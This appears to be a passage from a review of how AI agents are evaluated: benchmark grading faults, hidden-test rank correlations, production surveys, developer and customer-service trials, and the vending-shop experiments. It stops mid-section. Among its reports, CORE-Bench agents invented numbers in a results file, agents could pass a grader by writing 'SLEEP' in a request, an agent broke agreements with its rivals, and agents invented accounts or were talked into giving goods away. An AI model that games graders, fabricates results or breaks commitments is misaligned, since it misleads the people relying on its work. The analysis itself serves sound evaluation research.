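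The OSWorld figure is probably too large. Website changes had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks (28%), but the score could be 28 points too low only if the agent would otherwise have passed all 13.

Zhu and colleagues also used their checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can break into websites. In one kind of attack, the intruder makes the database pause whenever a guess is correct and learns its contents from the delays. The grader looked for the pause command, `SLEEP`, in the database's log, so an agent could pass by writing the word anywhere in a request, even if the database never paused. This fault alone inflated results by 32.5%.

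### Reading how an agent got its result

Grading only the final answer doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from good work. Kapoor and colleagues therefore used a language model, GPT-5, to check step-by-step records of agent runs from their Holistic Agent Leaderboard for problems such as shortcuts, broken instructions and obstacles outside the agent's control. The check covered only 2,184 of the 21,730 runs they had collected, about a tenth, from four benchmarks.

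Some agents took shortcuts on CORE-Bench, where the task is to rerun the code behind a research paper and report the result. One agent couldn't complete the simulations needed to compare the energy use of several methods of scheduling computer work, so it named the method it thought would typically use the most. Another couldn't get a program to run, so it inserted invented numbers into the file. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents found the official answer online in eight cases. At least two of those agents chose not to use it.

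Obstacles such as a crashed browser or a missing file probably lowered some scores. Agents met at least one in 56% of failed runs and 2% of successful runs on AssistantBench, 44% and 28% on the scientific coding test SciCode, and 40% and 11% on CORE-Bench. Kapoor and colleagues couldn't determine how many of the failed runs would have succeeded without the obstacle, because that would have required replaying them with the problem fixed.

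The team also found from the records that one of the τ-bench harnesses showed the agent examples of good conversations, some of which came from the test itself. They had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this harness and had to discard the scores. In one of those runs, an agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. The benchmark scores that mistake 0, the same as a harmless failure.

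People checked samples of the runs GPT-5 had flagged and agreed with it in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the benchmark. They didn't check the runs it hadn't flagged, so it may have missed other shortcuts. According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), the leaderboard's data has since grown to 29,923 runs of 54 models, which makes it even less practical for people to read every run.

### When reviewers disagree

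Expert judgement is also imperfect. The maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the changes that their own projects had merged. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers agreed with the agent-assisted review about the type of fault in 74% of cases.

In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) measured disagreement among ordinary users. People submitted web tasks, watched two agents attempt them and chose the better one or declared a tie. The researchers then showed 25 of these comparisons to new people and to two LLM judges.

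| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and the original user | 68% |
| o4-mini and the original user | 58% |
| Majority of the new people and the original user | 63.2% |
| New people with one another | 57.6% |

These numbers don't clearly support Anupam and colleagues' conclusion that there is a sizable gap between people and LLM judges. GPT-4o agreed with the original users slightly more often than the new people did. The first three percentages also fit 13, 11 and 12 matches out of 19 comparisons better than they fit any counts out of 25. If there were 19 comparisons, those percentages differ by only one or two matches.

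The results without ties are better evidence for their conclusion. With ties left out, the majority of the new annotators agreed with the original user every time, and individual annotators agreed with one another 83% of the time. People mostly agreed on which agent was better, but not on whether the difference was large enough to matter. The researchers don't report agreement without ties for the LLM judges, so it is unclear whether the judges would have improved as much. These results can't be compared directly with WebJudge's agreement with people, because WebJudge only classifies single runs as successes or failures.

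METR's maintainers may have disagreed in a similar way. They rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being ready to merge, but accepted only 68%. When METR counted any AI change that reached this 80% mark as a success, the scores were still roughly half the automated scores. The maintainers' exact threshold for accepting a change therefore doesn't explain the gap.

### What re-marking costs

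People in the *BrowserArena* study took an average of 57 seconds to compare two web agents. Reviewing code requires people who are scarcer and more expensive to hire. OpenAI's audit used five engineers for each of 286 tasks, so it needed 1,430 reviews before anyone dealt with the disagreements.

Reviewing an agent's work can cost much more than running the agent. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* gives a median cost of $163 for one run of a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. If a developer needed 20 minutes per solution and charged $100 an hour, reviewing all 50 would cost about $1,700. Each new agent would need its own review, whereas automated tests cost almost nothing to rerun.

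An evaluator can save money by re-marking only a sample, as long as it includes work that failed. If experts accept a share $v$ of the work that passed and a share $w$ of the work that failed, the estimated success rate is

$$p = S\,v + (1-S)\,w$$

Suppose an agent scores 80%, and experts accept 75% of a sample of its passes and 20% of a sample of its failures. The estimated share of its work that experts would accept is then 64%. Reviewing only the passes would have given 60%. About 100 reviews of passed work are enough to estimate $v$, the share of passes that experts accept, to within 10 percentage points, and about 400 are enough to estimate it to within 5.

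A pass rate corrected by re-marking one agent's work may not apply to the next agent. Agents can try many solutions against the same tests and keep whatever scores best, so a newer agent may have found weaknesses in the grader that the older one never used. The work that experts re-mark has to come from the agent a company intends to use.

Benchmark developers could also publish what their reviewers find, so that each buyer doesn't have to repeat the work. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should have an audit trail that includes audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

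## Hidden tests and whether rankings carry over

Developers can fit an agent to a public benchmark without meaning to. They try a change, run the benchmark, and keep the change if the score goes up. Part of the gain may be a real improvement, and part may be luck or a quirk of those tasks. Only the real improvement should carry over to a hidden test, whose tasks developers can't practise on.

*Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) describes a clear case, from outside the field of agents, of a public leaderboard gain that didn't carry over to the private score. One entry included a set of late corrections, the best of about 20 candidates, that improved the public score by 0.0092 but made the private score 0.0003 worse. The tuning as a whole was still useful, since public and private scores moved in the same direction in 45 of 65 comparisons.

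### Rank correlation in a small example

Suppose that five agents take a public test and a hidden one.

| Agent | Public score | Hidden score | Public rank | Hidden rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 55 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 74 | 66 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 69 | 61 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 65 | 52 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 58 | 47 | 5 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how similar the two orders are. If there are $n$ agents without ties, and $d_i$ is the difference between agent $i$'s two ranks, then

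$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 6}{5\times 24} = 0.7$$

A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relation. Kendall's τ counts pairs of agents instead. Eight of the ten pairs keep their order and two (A–B and A–C) switch, so τ is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6.

All five agents scored lower on the hidden tasks, probably because those tasks were harder. But A lost 25 points, while the others lost 8 to 13. Tuning to the public tasks would explain A's larger drop, but so could bad luck.

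Real results can be just as ambiguous. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) randomly split 1,000 tool-use tasks into public and private halves and tested 20 models on both. Nineteen scored higher on the public half, by up to 9.6 points, while Kimi K2.5 scored 0.8 points lower. If the public half happened to contain easier tasks, that would raise every model's score on it, but would not easily explain why the average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and only 4.8 for Anthropic's. The paper treats such gaps as a reason to investigate, not as proof that a model had seen the public tasks.

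### What a hidden test should hold back

*AI Agents That Matter*, released in 2024 and published in 2025, argues that hidden tests often need more than new examples of familiar tasks. The more general an agent is claimed to be, the more the hidden tasks should differ from the ones its developers could practise on. The paper applies this rule to 17 agent benchmarks.

| Claim about the agent | What to hold back | Benchmarks that do so |
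|---|---|---|
| Does one task under fixed conditions | New examples | 1 of 1 |
| Does one task even if conditions change | Examples under changed conditions, such as a redesigned website | 3 of 6 |
| Does any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Works in any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks pass, even counting those whose designers had merely said they would add a hidden set.

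The paper's main example is STeP, an agent that at the time led the leaderboard of WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of websites. STeP scored 35.8%, over ten points more than the next agent, but its developers had written fixed procedures for WebArena's tasks. To open a Reddit user's profile, for instance, the agent added "/user/" and the user's name to the web address. This stops working if the site changes its addresses, and it doesn't help on sites the developers hadn't prepared for. Tasks on an unfamiliar website would reveal this weakness, but new Reddit tasks of the same kind wouldn't.

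By this argument, STeP's developers did nothing wrong. They wanted an agent for a fixed set of known tasks, and a company with such a set might want the same. The score is misleading only if someone reads it as a measure of general skill at using the web.

Hiding a test's tasks also prevents outsiders from checking them for faults. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-Bench Pro by examining its public tasks.

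### The AssetOpsBench competition

AssetOpsBench tests agents that help maintain industrial equipment, such as the chillers that cool large buildings. In late 2025 it was the basis of a competition with a hidden final round. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results.

Teams in the planning track changed how an agent breaks a request into steps, while teams in the execution track changed how it carries out a fixed plan. All teams had to use the same model, LLaMA-3-70B. After each attempt, a team learned its score on 11 public tasks and which ones it had failed, but it never saw the wording of the tasks, so it could tune its agent only by trial and error. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden tasks.

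| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Different public scores | 8 | 5 |
| Mean public score | 54.03 | 54.55 |
| Mean hidden score | 42.73 | 53.15 |
| Rank correlation | 0.69 | −0.13 |

On the execution track, the average score barely changed between the public and hidden tests, but the rankings changed substantially. The public leader dropped from 8 solved tasks to 5, and two teams rose from 5 to 7. On the planning track, the rankings partly carried over, but the average fell by 11 points. Some of that fall may come from choosing each team's best public entry, which favours lucky ones, and the hidden tasks may also have been harder. Four teams tied for the top public planning score, and two of them had apparently submitted the organisers' starter code with little or no change.

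Eight of the 11 hidden tasks listed concern machines that also appear in the public tasks, although the main text says the hidden tasks came from unseen classes of equipment. One public task is to find a machine's events in June 2020, and its hidden counterpart covers only the first week of that month. The competition therefore tested whether agents could handle similar requests about mostly familiar machines, and even then the execution ranking didn't carry over to the hidden tasks.

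### How much a dozen teams can show

This competition had 149 registered teams, the figure people often cite. Only 24 named teams got a public score above zero, and 11 received a final rank, which required a valid entry in both tracks.

The planning correlation also has two reported values. *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, a later position paper by Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, repeats 0.69 for 20 teams. An appendix to the earlier analysis gives 0.62 with a p-value of 0.04. That p-value is consistent with 11 teams, but with 20 it would be below 0.01, so the lower correlation probably covers only the teams with a final rank. The p-value of 0.71 for execution also fits 11 teams slightly better than the stated 13.

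The uncertainty matters more than the choice between these figures. The last row assumes that the appendix used 11 teams.

| Track | Teams | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 13 | −0.13 | −0.64 to 0.45 |
| Planning, main text | 20 | 0.69 | 0.35 to 0.87 |
| Planning, appendix | 11 | 0.62 | 0.03 to 0.89 |

The data are compatible with a moderate positive correlation between public execution scores and performance on the hidden tests, so Patel, Shyalika and colleagues go too far in concluding that the public scores have no predictive value. The position paper more cautiously calls the result suggestive. Estimating a correlation near zero to within 0.2 either way would take nearly 100 teams.

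Even with more teams, 11 tasks would be very few. At a success rate of 55%, chance can shift a score on 11 pass-or-fail tasks by about 15 points (one standard deviation). *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) reports errors of a similar size for real agents: estimates from 10 tasks missed the pass rate on the full set of about 520 by 9 to 12 points on average. If $\sigma_T$ is the spread in the teams' true ability and $\sigma_E$ the chance error in each test, the expected correlation between two tests is roughly

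$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

With a true spread of 10 points and a chance error of 15, the expected correlation is only 0.31, even if no team has tuned anything. The true spread may well have been small, since all the teams used the same model and could change only part of the code. The low correlation is therefore weak evidence of tuning.

The official ranking also depended on a mismatch in scales. One component was meant to count for 10% of the final score, but it had almost no effect because it ran from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100. Putting it on the same scale would have swapped first and second place.

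### Ranking agents by predictive validity

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues propose to rank agents by predictive validity instead of by average score. To measure this correlation between ranks inside and outside the test, they suggest three checks, in order of difficulty:

- **Held-out tasks:** split the benchmark at random and compare the rankings on the two parts. Passing this check proves little, but failing it is serious.
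- **New subject:** rank the agents on five of the benchmark's six subjects and test them on the sixth, for example on hydraulic pumps after ranking them on chillers.
- **Altered requests:** keep the task but rephrase it, rename the machine, express the dates differently or add irrelevant details.

A correlation describes a whole leaderboard, so it can't rank individual agents. For that, the position paper gives each agent $c$ a score:

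$$PV(c) = \alpha\,\bar Y_c-\beta\,\sigma_{c}-\gamma\,\text{IQR}_c$$

Here $\bar Y_c$ is the agent's average on the benchmark, $\sigma_c$ is how much its rank varies across the three checks, and $\text{IQR}_c$ is the spread of the middle half of its task scores. The weights are still undecided.

Rewarding agents whose rank holds up is sensible, but the formula needs work. It subtracts rank places from an average score, which risks repeating the competition's mistake of mixing scales. The last term also gives odd results on pass-or-fail tasks, where it is 0 for an agent that passes 80% and 1 for an agent that passes 70%.

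The position paper also names results that would refute it. For example, its case holds only if the correlation is below 0.85 on at least two of the three checks and the new top ten differs from the old one by at least one agent. Both conditions are easy to meet, since a single changed agent satisfies the second and chance alone can push a correlation below 0.85 on a short test.

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues acknowledge that they have not run the experiment. All their evidence comes from industrial maintenance, much of it from unpublished project reports. In one maintenance benchmark, the pass rate fell from 84.1% on bearings to 42.7% on motors. This drop doesn't show that a different agent would have come first on motors.

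### Why rankings held up in another study

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* seems to suggest the opposite. It tests whether a subset of a benchmark's tasks can stand in for the whole, using results from eight benchmarks and 33 harnesses. The best selection method for each benchmark gave average rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.96, even for newer agents or harnesses not used to choose the tasks. Predictions of the actual scores were much less stable, since a shift shared by all agents makes them wrong without changing the ranking. Their $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average score, fell from 0.90 to as low as 0.54.

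The study recommends running only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, because these best distinguish between agents. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% on the seven benchmarks that had enough tasks in that range.

However, the full benchmark contains the subset, and both rankings use the same runs. If all agents were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the scores on a random half of the tasks would still correlate with the full scores at about 0.7. The AssetOpsBench organisers compared 11 tasks with 11 different ones, so overlap did not raise their correlation.

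The two findings are therefore compatible. The larger study compared agents built on many different models, whose abilities probably varied much more than those of teams sharing one model. It also usually had more tasks. When it had very few, its rankings were unreliable too. Random sets of four SciCode tasks gave an average correlation of 0.36, with a low of −0.19.

The study also does not show that models keep their order when the harness changes. Changing the harness can greatly affect scores, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 11 points this way in AlphaEval. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* measures the stability of model rankings directly with a coefficient that is 1 when different harnesses rank the models identically. It was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard but 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web, though with wide uncertainty. Rankings of model and harness combinations were much more reliable, with coefficients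 of at least 0.93 on all nine benchmarks. A buyer can therefore trust a ranking of complete agents more than a claim about which model is best.

Adding more tasks to a benchmark would barely help with that second claim. On Online-Mind2Web, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153, because the uncertainty comes from the harnesses. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

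Some evidence suggests that rankings also carry over to entirely different benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* compared its ranking of models with four outside benchmarks. A simple average of scores put about 73% of pairs in the same order as the outside benchmarks, and an estimate that accounted for harnesses and tasks put 89% in the same order. These figures are rough because three of the four comparisons had only six or seven models.

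### Agreement between two tests

A hidden test usually has the same designers, tools and grader as the public one, so it can have the same faults. The agent in Berkeley's example, whose database stored a seed instead of its users' values, would also have passed a hidden test that generated its values the same way. Scores on the two tests could match perfectly even though the database was useless.

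Hidden tests can also underestimate how well an agent will do in real use, because the agent normally works alone in them, while a real user can point out a mistake. *AI Agents That Matter* cites an experiment in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success on hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%.

The same paper suggests giving the test's leading agents the corresponding real task, such as shopping on Amazon after shopping in a simulated store. For industrial maintenance, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues want to compare benchmark ranks with how often operators overrule an agent, how many false alarms it raises and whether incidents become rarer, but they have no such data. Even a willing company would struggle to collect it, because a useful rank correlation needs dozens of agents doing comparable work, and few companies run more than one or two.

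## Surveys and field studies of agents in use

Few companies run enough agents to rank them by their results in production, so researchers have mostly surveyed teams about how they use agents, run trials that randomly assigned who got one, and collected public signs of use such as downloads.

### How teams judge their own agents

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 and received 306 survey responses from people who build agents. Their main results cover the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot.

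Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a system. The other five built their own, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

Respondents could skip any question, so the survey percentages cover far fewer than 86 systems.

| Practice | Share | Number who answered |
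|---|---|---|
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 31 |
| An LLM judge checks it | 52% | 31 |
| The agent runs at most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 |
| The agent runs fewer than five steps | 47% | 60 |

The first figure is based on 31 answers, so its margin of error is about 15 points either way, even if the respondents were typical. They may not have been, since the researchers recruited through their own networks and through events for agent developers. Pan and colleagues advise against reading the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

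The interviews show why teams go without benchmarks. One team builds voice agents with private tools and local dialogue for each client, so a test made for one client is of little use for another. Regulated fields have hardly any public data, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. Public benchmarks may not help much either. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) searched more than 1,300 benchmark papers and found no benchmark that met all its criteria for government use, such as realistic tasks and attention to the process as well as the result.

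Some teams also learn too late whether the agent was right. One agent in the interviews helps clinicians get insurance approval for a patient's treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The agent decides how to carry out each step but can't change the order.

If an agent overlooks a condition in a patient's insurance policy, the team using it may find out only when the approval is delayed or somebody loses money, whereas a programmer can run tests and see at once that code is broken. The team therefore uses an LLM judge, which rates how confident it is in each of the agent's responses. Experts review the doubtful cases and a random sample of the others. That sample is the team's only early warning of mistakes that the judge accepted with high confidence.

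### Success with limits and a human checker

Teams make agents reliable enough for production partly by restricting what the agents can do. Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows instead of letting the agent plan freely. One agent investigates faults in live systems but can only write a report for engineers. Others work in a sandbox, a separate environment where a program checks each change before it reaches the real system.

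A hypothetical agent shows how much such limits can matter. If it gets each step right 97% of the time and one mistake ruins a task, it completes 22% of 50-step tasks and 74% of ten-step tasks. Now add a person who approves all good results and catches a share $d$ of the bad ones. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the share of released work that is correct is

$$Q = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-d)}$$

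With $p$ at 74% and $d$ at 90%, about 97% of the released work is correct. On a benchmark of 50-step tasks, the same agent would score 22%. Both figures are right, but they differ because the benchmark measures the agent alone on long tasks, while the company measures the agent, its limits and its checker together. If a buyer relied on the 97% figure and removed the checker, only 74% of the released work would be correct.

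The survey has no comparable group of failed projects, so it can't show how well such restrictions work. Teams that gave up may have restricted their agents in the same ways. The survey does show that switching to a better model can make an existing system worse. One team had to keep older models running because its prompts and tests depended on how those models behaved, and newer models broke the workflow.

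### METR's trials with software developers

A randomised trial can show what difference an AI tool makes, because chance decides when people may use it. METR (2026) reviews two such trials, one that ran from February to June 2025 and a follow-up that began in August 2025. In both, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task.

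| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of them in the follow-up | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers in the follow-up | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The slowdown found in the first trial is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. The follow-up points towards a speed-up, but the intervals around both estimates include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of the developers who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

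This kind of selection makes a trial understate the benefit of AI. Suppose that AI halves the time for 40 of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 60. The true time saving is 20%. If developers hold back 20 of the 40 tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving on the remaining 80 tasks is 12.5%.

The first trial also had some of this selection. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks because they feared having to do them without AI. Large, open-ended projects were also hard to fit into the study's format.

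Developers' hours in the follow-up were also hard to count because some worked on something else while their agents ran. Some wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, a difference in quality that time alone doesn't measure. Such differences matter because the maintainers in METR's other study would have rejected much of the agents' code that passed its tests.

Surveys can measure productivity without taking AI away from people, but the answers may be wrong. Developers in the first trial overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median reported speed-up was threefold, and the median reported gain in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven people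 reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

Studies of coding assistants are also hard to combine. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes, while a single study typically uses five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for all settings.

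### A customer-service trial at Alibaba

In METR's trials, people used AI for their own work. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which an agent instead chatted directly with customers of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. It took place in August 2024, so the model is old, but the trial was large, with 647 service workers and 680,676 chats.

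Workers in one group supervised the agent on standard requests and handled all other chats themselves. Workers in the control group handled every chat themselves. Only 5.8% of the chats were standard enough for the agent, and of those it handled, it finished 35% without human help. It could therefore complete only about 2% of all chats alone. A test made up of standard requests would have left out most of the workers' job.

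Across all chats, the average duration fell by 3.2%, with no clear change in repeat contacts or ratings. On the chats suitable for the agent, the average duration fell by 16.8%, but the average rating dropped by 0.41 on a five-point scale. Ratings for the other chats rose slightly, apparently because the workers could give them more attention, a benefit that a benchmark of the agent alone would not measure.

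Wang and colleagues also matched the agent's chats with similar ones handled entirely by people.

| How the chat went | Share | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software detected a request beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| The supervisor chose to take over | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
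| Software detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |

The first row contains the agent's successes by the usual automation measure. Customers came back about as often as after a chat with a person, which suggests that the agent solved their problems equally well, but they liked the service much less. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction to how the agent communicated.

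The last row is weaker evidence because it includes only chats in which the customer became frustrated, while the matched human chats probably include many contented customers. Some of the drop in ratings would therefore appear even if the agent had caused none of the frustration. But the workers also put less effort into these chats after taking over, writing fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. A company that relies on people to rescue failed chats has to consider when they should step in.

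### Equal benchmark scores, different sales

A newer trial has both benchmark scores and field results for the same agent. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested Javo, a sales agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations, on 100 websites from May to September 2026. The trial randomly assigned each visitor to Javo, an agent based on GPT-5.2, or no agent. Some sites also had human sales staff. The two agents had the same tools and interface.

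Javo scored 73% on τ-bench's retail tasks, the same as the best general-purpose model in the comparison. On the websites, visitors who chatted with Javo were 21.6% more likely to buy, book or become a qualified sales lead than those who chatted with the GPT-5.2 agent. τ-bench tests whether an agent follows a shop's rules rather than whether it can sell, so this difference isn't a failure of the benchmark. Javo did score higher on SalesLLM, a simulated sales test, by 7.01 to 6.21 out of 10.

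Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and nobody independent reviewed the statistics. Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. He planned the trial assuming that 2.2% of visitors would buy, 8% would chat, and 8% of those who chatted would buy. Visitors who chatted would then make about 29% of purchases, so a 21.6% increase among them would raise total purchases by about 6%. Yet he reports 16.9% more revenue per visitor with Javo than with the GPT-5.2 agent, far above the 1% to 4% he had expected. That would require customers to spend considerably more per order, or far more of them to buy through the chat than he had assumed. Since Javo raised revenue by 10.0% compared with no agent, the figures also imply that the GPT-5.2 agent lowered it by about 6%.

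### A simulated vending business and a real shop

The company Andon Labs has tested agents by having them run the same kind of business in simulation and in real life. In Backlund and Petersson (2025), *Vending-Bench*, an agent starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for its vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the only human participant, who did one run.

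Results varied widely between runs, which the average does not show. In its shortest run, Claude thought a delivery had arrived before it had, failed to stock the machine and decided to close the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI.

The simulation used a formula to calculate what customers bought. For each product, GPT-4o chose a normal price, a normal sales volume and how strongly sales would fall if the price rose. The program then adjusted sales for the weather, the day and the range of products. The simulated customers could decline to buy but couldn't ask for a discount.

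In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and the shop lost money. Staff could message the model on Slack, and they talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that it had invented.

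Some of the real agent's problems resembled those in the simulation. The real agent imagined a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee and later promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Vending-Bench had already shown that an agent could lose track of its situation over a long run, but it could not have revealed how easily customers would talk the agent into bad deals.

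The models, tools and tasks all differed between the two results, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of moving from simulation to real use. The customers were also unusual. *Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025) covers seven real machines, used mostly by people at AI companies, who often tried to trick each agent several times a day. One customer persuaded an agent to sell him $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and then to let him pay the $1,000 with that credit. The agents might have had an easier time in an ordinary office.

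None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly intervened. A human reviewer stopped at least one absurd email, in which an agent tried to license algorithms from MIT for a customer. The agents would presumably have done worse without this help.

The real shop later improved. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company ran the agent on newer Claude models, gave it records of what each item had cost, and required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. Anthropic made these changes together, so the improvement doesn't show how much the newer models contributed. People still had to approve purchases and get the agent out of bad deals.

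According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version of the simulation draws on real deployments and adds dishonest suppliers and delivery problems. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, based a simulator on six months of sales from 99 real machines and tested its predictions against eight weeks of sales they had not used to build it. Predicted total sales were within 0.7% of the actual figure, but weekly predictions for individual machines were off by a weighted average of 47%. Repeating each machine's recent average would have given an error of 56%.

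This check used normal prices. Shi and colleagues themselves chose how the simulated customers respond to price changes, and they didn't validate those responses. An agent that earns more in AutoVend by changing its prices may therefore have found a strategy that works only with simulated customers.

Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a simulation. Vending Times reports that Claude Opus 5 finished a simulated vending competition in 2026 with the highest average balance, $11,182, but broke 11 agreements with its rivals. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said it was unclear whether the models knew they were in an experiment. AI Engineer (2026) gives this uncertainty as one reason the company moved on to real shops and a café.

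In these businesses, employees catch some of the mistakes. Willison (2026) reports that the agent running the Stockholm café ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the agent suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. The café's accounts would include the cost of the eggs but not of the accident the staff prevented.

### Does popularity measure quality?

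Download and installation counts are much easier to collect than trial results. In *AgentPulse*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) combined such counts with benchmark scores, online comments and signs of active maintenance for 50 agents. They found a rank correlation of 0.05 between benchmark performance and adoption, and concluded that an agent's ability doesn't predict how widely people use it.

The data don't support such a firm conclusion. With 50 agents, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3. More importantly, two of Gao and colleagues' scoring choices can hide a real relationship. They gave every agent without a published benchmark score the same neutral value of 0.5, and they gave agents with no public code repository, package or extension, including OpenAI's Codex, zero for adoption however many people used them.

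They also tested whether benchmark scores and online sentiment together predicted popularity among the 35 agents with public code. The correlation with GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow, was 0.52. The correlation doesn't show how much of the prediction came from the benchmark scores, and stars don't record whether an agent completed anyone's task.

Even complete usage figures would not measure quality directly. People may choose an agent because it is cheap, works in their usual editor or comes with their employer's software. The coding agent Cline ranked seventh of 11 on SWE-bench Verified but had 3.7 million installations in one popular editor. Its users may value qualities that the benchmark does not measure, or many people may have installed it and never used it again. To find out, researchers would need to know how often people returned, what they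 asked for and whether they kept the agent's work.

### Failures that users never notice

A company's own records are more detailed, but they count only the failures that someone or something detects. Suppose agent A makes mistakes in 8% of its tasks and users notice three quarters of them, while agent B makes mistakes in 12% and users notice 40%. The company records a failure rate of 6% for A and 4.8% for B, so the worse agent looks better. This could easily happen if B explains its wrong answers more convincingly than A does.

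The Taobao trial measured quality by ratings and by repeat contacts within seven days, and both could miss some failures. Only 17% of chats received a rating. A repeat contact can reveal an unsolved problem, but a customer who gives up or believes a wrong answer doesn't come back. Replaying recorded conversations with a new model can also miss failures if nobody has identified the mistakes in the originals.

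Trials compare groups fairly, but they can measure only the outcomes that researchers think to record. They can also end before the damage appears, such as when poor code causes trouble a year later. Surveys can reveal problems that no log contains, but only if people notice and remember them. Surveys also usually miss people who have stopped using the agent.

To find unnoticed failures, a company has to check work that nobody has complained about, as the insurance team does with its random samples. If 1% of that work contains a serious mistake, an expert who reviews 300 random cases has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The expert also needs enough information to recognise the mistake, which in the insurance case means reading the patient's records and policy as well as the agent's answer.

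## Forecasts made before release and checked afterwards

Random checks of an agent's work can only begin once people are using it. A developer who wants to know earlier how a new model will behave has to forecast it, record the forecast, and check it by measuring the same thing after release. OpenAI did this in 2026 with deployment simulation, in which a new model responds to conversations that people had with an older one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and its results.

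The forecasts cover how often a model misbehaves, for example by lying about what a tool returned, but not how often it completes a task. An agent could therefore disappoint its users even if every forecast came true. Still, the study is a rare case in which a developer compared numerical predictions from a test with what happened in production.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose that someone asked GPT-5.2 to compare three phone contracts, read the answer, and then asked it to add a fourth. OpenAI could use this conversation to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4 as follows:

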